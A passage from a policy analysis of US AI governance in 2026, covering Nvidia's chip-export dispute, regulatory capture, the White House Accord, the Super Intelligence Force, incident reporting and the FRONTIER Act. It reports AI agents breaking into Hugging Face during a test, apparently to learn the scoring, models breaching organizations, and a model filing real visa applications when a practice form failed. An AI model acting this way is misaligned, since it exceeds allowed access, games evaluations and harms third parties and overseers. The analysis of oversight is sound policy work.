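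The politics changed in late October 2026, when the Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang told senators he had not believed she was an asset and had never given her sensitive information. He resigned on 12 November. Four days later, Commerce issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

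Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang by 23 November, after Trump and Vance pressed the directors to take him back. That day, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Huang could still get the president to intervene for him personally, but his standing no longer protected an important Nvidia customer.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that, while out of the job, he had spoken to Trump twice and to Vance once. He said Vance had offered to assure the board that Huang's return would pose no national security risk. Huang also said that Trump had asked for nothing in return and that he had not known the president held Nvidia stock, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Huang testified under oath, but he has a strong interest in how his account sounds, and no record of the calls is public.

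Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but he denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any and said it had found no proof against Megaspeed. Nvidia's general counsel had barred sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, after attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness", as quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

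In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked how Huang had put national security at risk for profit "and why our government let him do that". The second half of her question matters more for policy because only the Commerce Department could grant the licences Huang might request.

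### The appeals to slow down

Some company leaders have publicly asked for limits on themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. According to the Indian news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that his company would match the commitment.

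Trump refused to slow down, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September, he and six companies signed the White House Accord. The Associated Press reported that he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

Amodei's essay changed what two companies promised but had no visible effect on the president's position. The promised evaluators would be of some use, because people working inside a company can notice problems that a 30-day review before launch would miss. How useful they are will depend on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they can publish unwelcome findings.

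Companies have a harder time coordinating the pace of development on their own, because competitors who agree to release products more slowly may break antitrust law, even if they have good reasons. The antitrust protection OpenAI lobbied for would cover sharing information, which would help companies warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. A broader exemption could also protect an agreement that mainly served their profits.

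### How could one recognize capture?

In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, established companies seek strict rules that keep newcomers out. Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing this. Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Their definition includes lobbying for rules that are too weak, but excludes mistakes officials make without industry influence and influence that leads to a good rule.

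Most of Wei's interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy in 2024. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules designed to exclude competitors, which only three interviews discussed. One expert reasoned that AI developers weren't yet seeking such barriers because their products were not yet a commercial success. That argument is weaker now, since by October 2025 Anthropic was projecting annualized revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion for 2026. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a stronger reason to doubt that developers will seek such barriers: technology companies have seldom lobbied for them in recent decades, and have preferred to exploit existing rules.

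*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for regulatory capture in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025. It found 249 instances of what it classifies as capture mechanisms. One of the most common was the argument that regulation stifles innovation, but a company can make that argument honestly, and sometimes it is true. All four events took place outside the United States. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* acknowledges that the researchers can't show that attempts at capture caused citizens to lose influence, so the study is better evidence of how companies argue than of what they achieve.

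The H200 decision shows why capture is hard to prove even when the lobbying is well documented. Huang's interest matched the public's if selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, as Sacks maintains, but not if the chips would have strengthened China's military. Critics have the stronger case on the particular buyers that Commerce approved, because even someone who favours exports might object to selling to suppliers of the Chinese military.

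The motives of companies that support oversight are harder to determine. They may want to burden rivals, share the public's interest in avoiding a disaster, or worry about what they are building. These motives can coexist, and public statements don't show which ones a company has. Whom a company's preferred rule would burden is better evidence. The RAISE Act's revenue threshold exempted small start-ups but not the largest developers. If Anthropic's $40 million was meant to promote that kind of oversight, shutting out newcomers is an unlikely motive.

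Regulation that Anthropic supports could still help it against its large competitors. A former congressional staffer whom Wei interviewed suggested that big companies like to turn their existing practices into law so that others have to spend money catching up. Seeing Anthropic support a requirement it doesn't already meet would help rule this out. Its dispute with the Pentagon shows that it will lose business over some principles, but those concerned how customers use its models, not how the government oversees the company.

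OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI while its president helped fund the campaign against Bores. Both are consistent with wanting one federal overseer instead of many state ones, particularly if the federal one can't block a release. That preference looks mostly like ordinary self-interest, though a company worried about risk could also prefer a single competent tester to 50 different laws.

Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. Officials could publish companies' written comments on draft orders and frameworks, as agencies already do for ordinary rules, so that outsiders could compare them with the companies' public statements.

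## What do the White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force change?

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their own models, hire outside auditors and have their boards oversee the results. Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Neither gives the government a new legal power over AI developers, but some of the companies' promises now have dates attached, and the government has picked an official to design a system for reporting model misbehavior.

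### From the summer's break-ins to the Accord

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, also mentions an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

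Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) links the Accord to these break-ins and to Dario Amodei's September call for slower development. Trump had blamed such concerns on "negative forces" and repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

The break-ins probably explain the Accord's promise about hacking, but they explain less well why Trump wanted an agreement about risks he had dismissed. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes AI as a volatile issue in them, with voters worried about data centres, jobs and loss of control. A voluntary agreement let him respond to those worries without the regulation he opposes.

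### What the six companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not on the list.

Each company promised to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. Each company also committed to ensuring that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article in the partisan Western Journal that reproduces much of the accord. This promise is the hardest to keep, since two of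 the signatories had failed to prevent such behavior over the summer and nobody has shown a reliable way to prevent it.

An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to make its own assessment. An independent board committee is to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure the company fixes any problems.

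The arrangement closely resembles the one American law requires for company accounts. After Enron and other companies collapsed in accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made executives responsible for their internal financial controls and put an independent committee of the board in charge of the outside auditor. An executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The Accord has similar layers of checking but no penalty for anyone who ignores them.

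The Accord sets out no consequence for a company that breaks its promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump calls it "morally binding". The text does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. It is surprising that Trump signed this, since he has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

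The government has not appointed a common auditor or chosen a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. One company might give experienced researchers months of access to its models, while another pays a consultancy to check that the right documents exist. Both could truthfully report that an outside auditor had assessed them. The signatories have promised to meet regularly and agree on standards, which may make the audits more consistent, but they would write the standards for their own audits.

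The outside auditor's findings go to the company's board. The four promises don't require anyone to share those findings with the government or the public, so officials might never learn that a company had failed its audit. The board committee is also a weaker check at a company whose founder controls the shareholder vote, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, because he can replace directors who oppose him.

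### Who leads the Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, from 2017 to 2021. He has been Director of National Intelligence since August 2026 and coordinates 18 intelligence organizations, according to Infostart's *Donald Trump megint lépett egy váratlan MI-ügyben* (2026). The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reports that a senior White House official told the Wall Street Journal that the new role effectively made him the AI czar. David Sacks held that title until March.

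Clayton has three vice chairs. Andrew Ferguson runs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the civil service. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped pay for the election fund Leading the Future.

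When Trump announced the Force, its other members included JD Vance, Pete Hegseth, Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside advisers.

None of the four leaders represents Commerce, although the department can impose export controls and houses CAISI, whose senior officials now reportedly also answer to the White House. Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security are not represented among the leaders either, though Treasury Secretary Bessent is a member. Published member lists do not include Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but they may be incomplete.

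The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stephen Miller has since replaced Wiles as chief of staff. Wiles had pushed for the June order, so the Force may have lost a sympathetic reader of its reports.

Most public knowledge of the charter comes from press reports. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a review of risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. The final report is also supposed to cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The press accounts mention no budget, and El Cronista noted that Trump did not specify in his announcement what authority the group would have. The group can presumably borrow staff from its members' departments, but it can't order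 a company to do anything.

Even the deadline for the Force's recommendations is unclear. Early reports gave it 120 days, which would end on 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement on 4 October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the period began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, so it would end on 12 February.

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the White House announced the Force had formally established itself "for 120 days". If the Force expires in February, it will have less than two weeks to deal with the Accord's last promises, which fall due on 31 January. Trump could extend it, and probably would if he still found it useful.

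### The October meeting

At the first meeting, on 15 October, the Force divided its work among three committees. Michael took incident reporting and response, Ferguson took law enforcement and responsibility, and Kupor took critical infrastructure. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, were to run a working group on the Accord. Cairncross's successor, Kirsten Davies, may have taken over his role.

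Some of these assignments are odd. The federal personnel office has little to do with power stations or hospital networks, while CISA, which exists partly to protect them, is not part of the leadership. Kupor's committee could still work well if it relies on CISA's depleted staff.

The Force also asked the president's science and technology council, which Sacks co-chairs, for a report on AI risk. It will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", meaning whether developers can control their models and who is responsible for the damage if they can't. Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead the study. In September Sacks was still dismissing the alarm about AI, so a reassuring report from him would not be an independent second opinion. He could nonetheless write a good report, and readers who distrust alarm might take his warnings more seriously than Amodei's.

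According to the White House account of the meeting, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

### Reporting incidents

The Force's first test came from an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the episode itself and disclosed it publicly in October.

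The Force's leaders then told developers they must disclose such incidents immediately. Stan quotes them as warning that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They did not cite a law requiring disclosure or say what they would do to a company that did not disclose an incident.

Michael's committee is to design a system through which developers warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents, although companies did not yet have a settled place to report them.

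On 17 October Clayton told Lara Trump, the president's daughter-in-law, on her television programme that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat". He said a developer could not blame an autonomous agent for what it did, adding "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk (2026). He also said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations patch their systems. He may have meant other incidents that Anthropic disclosed at the same time as the visa case, because the State Department reported no compromise in that case.

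MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering mandatory reporting, and Hindustan Times says the Force's charter raises the same question. But Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* reports that the Force is to recommend improvements under existing law, with a preference for voluntary standards. Both could be true, since the Force can recommend a new statute while doing what it can under existing law. Existing law might also allow mandatory reporting, because a new order could invoke the Defense Production Act to require incident reports, as Biden's order did for training runs. Trump scrapped that method, so he would have to explain why he was reviving it.

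A duty to report also needs a sensible definition of an incident. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, yet GovAI notes that state officials decided the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold. If a break-in by hundreds of agents didn't qualify, 20 bad visa forms surely wouldn't. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But a shorter deadline doesn't help if the company has no duty to report the event.

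GovAI also wants independent investigations after incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave limited access to outside investigators, who drew some useful lessons but left important questions open. Hoefer, a lobbyist, argues more modestly that AI harms are easier to deal with when everyone works from the same factual record. He is right, but the record will be shared only if Michael's system lets people outside the government see it.

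Michael is an awkward choice to receive companies' reports of their own mistakes because he works for the department that blacklisted Anthropic, and he has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls. His fellow vice chair, Ferguson, is investigating several of the same developers. In aviation, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can. Companies might tell a similar AI reporting office more than they would tell Michael.

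Still, there is a case for Michael. An agent that has escaped a test may still be inside someone's network, and an official backed by the Pentagon's cyber staff can respond that night. The government could have both an emergency line to Michael's office and a separate confidential system for near misses.

### The December meeting

On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The White House statement, reported by CNA (2026), gave dates for four of the promises.

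| Due date | Promise | White House's verb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim to" |

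The dates are progress because the signed text had none. A journalist or senator can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, and a company with no answer will look bad. None of the dates had arrived by early December, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would meet them.

The schedule is less encouraging because companies are supposed to hire an auditor by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditor will therefore sign up without knowing exactly what it has to check. It may help write better standards, but it could also end up assessing work it advised on.

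The provision for a board committee comes last in the timetable and has the softest wording. In financial auditing, the committee chooses the auditor so that the executives being audited don't. Under this timetable, executives at a company without a suitable committee could choose the auditor before the new committee has met. The boards could easily fix this by meeting in December.

The meeting also covered recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secure. The White House repeated the government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That wording does not rule out a narrower or later threat. The statement does suggest that the companies are telling officials about such discoveries, which is one thing the Accord's supporters hoped regular meetings would achieve.

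### Which of these bodies can compel anything?

Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any AI wrongdoing, but his own group could not.

| Body | Leader | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Clayton | None; it recommends and coordinates |
| Accord working group | Clayton, with the National Cyber Director | None; it follows up voluntary promises |
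| Justice Department task force | Two senior Justice officials | None of its own; Justice can subpoena, sue and prosecute |
| FTC | Ferguson | Can demand documents and testimony, and bring cases |

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, two days before Clayton's group first met, and announced it on 5 November. According to the National Law Review (2026), the task force coordinates the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI, keeps offices from interfering with each other's work, recommends priorities, and writes guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance. It also absorbs an AI task force announced in January and serves as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force.

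The memorandum mostly covers foreign governments, criminal gangs and people who use AI for fraud. It also mentions companies engaged in "fraud or other unlawful conduct", so a developer could become a target. But no federal law obviously makes it a crime to fail to control an agent. The computer-crime statute generally requires that the accused acted knowingly or intentionally, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. A company that knew its agents were breaking in and let them continue would be easier to charge.

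If the task force asks, prosecutors are supposed to notify it before they open an AI investigation, and again before they bring charges or settle. According to the National Law Review, this tends to slow investigations and gives defence lawyers another place to argue their case. This matters because several likely targets have chief executives who can call the president. But without some coordination, two US attorneys could bring contradictory cases over the same break-in.

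The FTC's inquiry began before either task force existed, so Clayton's group did not start it. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Axios reported that the work had been under way for weeks. The connection between the inquiry and Clayton's group is Ferguson, who has a leading part in both.

That could strengthen the Accord, since a company that ignores Clayton knows Ferguson is also on the Force. It could also weaken the investigation if the White House decides that a lawsuit against a signatory would be embarrassing. Federal law limits what the FTC can do with documents it obtains by compulsion, so Ferguson can't simply hand them to the rest of the Force. Outsiders can't tell how strictly he separates his two jobs.

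The Accord might also give the FTC something to enforce. The agency has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive practices for more than two decades, and it could try the same argument against a developer that advertised an independent audit and never arranged one. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. That seems feasible when the customer is a bank choosing a model, and harder when it is someone using a free chatbot.

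Anthropic may also face pressure from securities law. It filed for a stock-market listing in October, and companies can be liable for false statements in the documents they give investors. This would include any false description of Anthropic's Accord audits.

### Does one coordinator help?

As late as August, AI companies had no designated contact at the White House. In the June dispute over Fable 5, a coordinator with access to the president could have told Anthropic which official's demands mattered and stopped one department from threatening the company while another approved its customers. Clayton is a reasonable person to solve this problem because he has security clearances, experience regulating a wealthy and vocal industry, and no known conflict with Anthropic.

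The results are mixed so far. The Force got the companies to accept dates within two months of its first meeting, which no earlier group had done. But it has also added a chairman, three committees and a working group to the offices already involved. A developer still deals with the NSA and the National Cyber Director over the review, and with Commerce over export controls. It should presumably also contact Michael if a model escapes during a test.

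Clayton can bring these officials together and take a dispute to Trump, but he can't sign or withdraw an export control. Lutnick holds that power, as Bessent found over Megaspeed. The Force would be more convincing as a single coordinator if the Commerce Department, which has the strongest legal power over models, helped lead it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it was a public-relations exercise, according to Hindustan Times. To these critics, better coordination does little good when the companies decide for themselves how to test their models and what to do with the results.

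The administration considers that a strength. Bessent told Axios in October that "the people at the labs" had to accept responsibility, and called on the industry to produce solutions. Developers know their models best, and a government tester with 30 days and a few dozen staff will miss things that a good internal team would catch. A company that is responsible for its model's behaviour also has less excuse to blame the official who approved the model.

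But responsibility means little unless a company faces consequences for failing. OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal safety teams before the summer, and their models broke into other organizations anyway. Both companies reported the incidents and changed their practices, partly out of concern for safety and partly because they are under close scrutiny. A company that signed the Accord but cared less about safety would also face no penalties for failing.

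Two of the signatories seem to agree. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies separately repeated their calls for tighter rules. They pointed to their own decisions to pause testing and hold back models that did not meet their standards. Those pauses show that self-restraint is possible, but pausing costs money, so a company that does it voluntarily has good reason to want its rivals to face the same rule.

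Clayton has defended his approach by comparing it with finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve developed risk models together with the industry. The comparison weakens his case, because banks were cooperating with regulators who could inspect their books, fine them and, in the Federal Reserve's case, restrict their business. Nobody on the Force has comparable powers over an AI developer. Clayton will probably need some of the SEC's authority to get the kind of cooperation he remembers from his time there.

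### A self-regulatory body

A third option, between voluntary promises and a federal regulator, is for the industry to fund a body that polices its member companies. The tester that Sacks mocked as a "DMV for AI" would be one version of this.

The securities industry already has something similar. Congress authorized self-regulatory associations for securities dealers in 1938, and the present one is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit. Almost any firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it through fees, but people from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on its board.

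The SEC supervises all of this. It has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot exercise that much government power by itself. Clayton knows this arrangement well because he oversaw FINRA for more than three years.

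An AI version would have some of the same advantages. It could pay salaries that attract people who understand frontier models, which CAISI cannot easily do on its small budget, and it could update its rules faster than Congress. It could also avoid the queue that Sacks fears. FINRA mostly examines how firms behave and does not approve each trade in advance. An AI body could likewise examine a developer's safeguards and incident records once or twice a year without holding up every release.

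Sacks's other objection, that large companies would use the body to burden start-ups, is harder to answer. Fees that rise with revenue and rules that cover only developers of the most capable models would help. But the largest companies would still supply most of the money and much of the expertise, and they would be tempted to write standards that match what they already do.

FINRA's record is a warning against relying too heavily on such a body. A review that FINRA commissioned after the Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford frauds found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover them. Madoff had once held senior posts in FINRA's predecessor. An examiner who depends on the industry for a salary, and perhaps for the next job, may be slow to suspect its most respected members.

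Federal law also gives AI no equivalent of the SEC. Without a statute, a self-regulatory body could not make developers join, and the one most in need of supervision could stay out or leave after a bad report. The body would also need an agency, such as Commerce, to approve its rules and hear appeals. The draft bill described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) would not create a self-regulatory body, but it would require outside evaluators to register with Commerce and report imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours, whereas an auditor under the Accord would report them to the company's board.

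The companies can begin oversight before Congress acts. Stock exchanges disciplined their own members long before Congress put the exchanges under federal supervision in the 1930s, after the crash of 1929 had shown how little that discipline achieved. The Accord's signatories could agree on one auditing standard, publish the results and let an outside group decide who had met it. A later law could build on this arrangement, which would also show fairly quickly which of the six companies were willing to be judged by outsiders.

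## How can Congress, the states and the courts shift control?

Congress could turn the White House Accord's promises into legal duties. By statute, it can create an agency that no president can abolish by order, require developers to report incidents or submit models for testing, and fine those that refuse. It can also fund the work. A House draft from June 2026 would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Authorization only permits spending, so the appropriations committees could still provide less.

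All of this requires legislation, which Trump can veto until January 2029. Congress can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and reject nominees without his signature.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, and the new Congress meets in January.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 260 | 56 |
| Republicans | 173 | 44 |
| Undecided in early December | 2 | 0 |
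| Votes needed to override a veto, if everyone votes | 290 | 67 |
| Republican votes Democrats would need for that | 28 to 30 | 11 |

The two undecided House seats are in Louisiana, which holds runoffs on 12 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). Democrat Mary Peltola won Alaska's race, the last Senate race to be decided, according to NPR's *These are the races in the House that haven't been called yet* (2026).

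Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats have to win over four Republicans before a bill can face a veto. Overriding a veto is much harder, though Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill in January 2021. Lawmakers like to attach other measures to that bill because it passes every year. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were trying to add chip export limits this autumn, with support from both Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to succeed him. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, taking that decision away from Commerce. Congress could add a rule on frontier models the same way if leaders of both parties wanted it.

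Investigations will come sooner. On election night Senator Ed Markey suggested that Democrats would issue many subpoenas. But a subpoena works better on a company than on a White House adviser. If an adviser refuses to testify, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to the president. Congress can also sue, but that is slow. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not answer their questions until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

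Congressional committees could get around some White House refusals to release records by asking AI developers for them. The White House has refused to release its messages about which partners it had "cleared" for early access to models, but those messages went to AI companies, which presumably kept them. The companies would have a hard time claiming a privilege that belongs to the president.

The Senate majority can also bargain over appointments. Kirsten Davies needs its approval to become permanent National Cyber Director, and so would anyone Trump chose to replace Howard Lutnick. Before voting, senators could, for example, ask a nominee to promise to publish the review framework.

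### Who in Congress would handle AI?

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split the draft into separate bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The Science Committee approved its share in July. None of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

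The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Energy and Commerce is the main committee responsible for it, and the Science Committee shares that responsibility (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren are the senior Democrats on those committees in the outgoing Congress. Both also belong to the House Democratic Commission on AI, whose co-chairs said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (quoted in Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Trahan therefore has to persuade members of her own party who can hold up her bill. She also has to start again in January, because bills that haven't passed lapse with the old Congress.

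A select committee could examine the whole subject. House select committees usually investigate and recommend, while the permanent committees keep the power to write bills. Jeffries had not ruled one out as of October, although incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer hasn't taken a position on the proposal.

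Congress has created a powerful joint committee before. From 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to both chambers, which joint committees normally can't do. Its members understood the technology well, but critics came to see them as promoters of the nuclear industry they were supposed to supervise. A joint committee on AI would run the same risk. Spreading the work over eight committees reduces that risk but also makes legislation less likely to pass.

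House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran lead its more than two dozen members. They plan to help write bills and to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out quickly what happened when an AI system malfunctions. A caucus can't approve a bill or subpoena anyone, so it will depend on what those contacts choose to tell it.

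### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The June draft gave oversight to CAISI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) instead gives it to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint without a Senate vote.

The duties grow with the size of the company.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
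| Large frontier | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year; report risks from internal use of models |
| Very large frontier | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

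An annual auditor would check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough, and would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. This is a clear improvement on the Accord, which sends unfavourable findings to the company's board. The company would still choose its verifier, but the Under Secretary could revoke the licence of a verifier that did poor work. The bill makes verifiers immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so victims of an AI disaster would have little recourse against a careless one.

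Most of these rules would carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Reportable incidents include "loss of control" of a model, a term the bill doesn't define. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count, but a developer could argue that its agents were just following its instructions poorly.

The Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. This looks like a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, and dangerous models may eventually fall below the thresholds.

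The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", which roughly means a present or impending risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison. The bill doesn't require government testing before release.

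Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to have tools it can use before a catastrophe is imminent. That criticism seems right, because if a verifier reported a serious weakness that nobody had yet exploited, the Secretary could do little except ask for another assessment.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, when Lutnick's 18-day export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, Anthropic would have had a good argument against an emergency order, because a jailbreak that exposed a few software flaws hardly meets the bill's definition of such a risk. But Lutnick could have cited a different reason, such as keeping the model from foreign militaries, and still used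 export law. If he had issued a provisional order instead, Anthropic could have asked the department for a hearing but could not have gone to court until a final order, except to argue that the law was unconstitutional.

The bill would make Commerce explain its reasoning, but the cabinet secretary who now holds the export power would still make the final decision.

### State law under the bill, and Trahan's revision

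Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still protect children, enforce general consumer and privacy law, and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

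The June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed it. The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower and has no end date. In return, state attorneys general could sue for penalties and ask to receive companies' reports.

The bill's timing is a weakness because it could leave developers under neither state nor federal rules for part of the first year. The bill gives no later date for overriding state law, so the override would presumably take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to leave state laws alone until the replacements are ready.

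Trahan is now rewriting the clause. An outline she released on 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep more protective laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules covering recursive self-improvement, where AI does much of the work of creating its successors with little human involvement. By the end of November, she had not published the full text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

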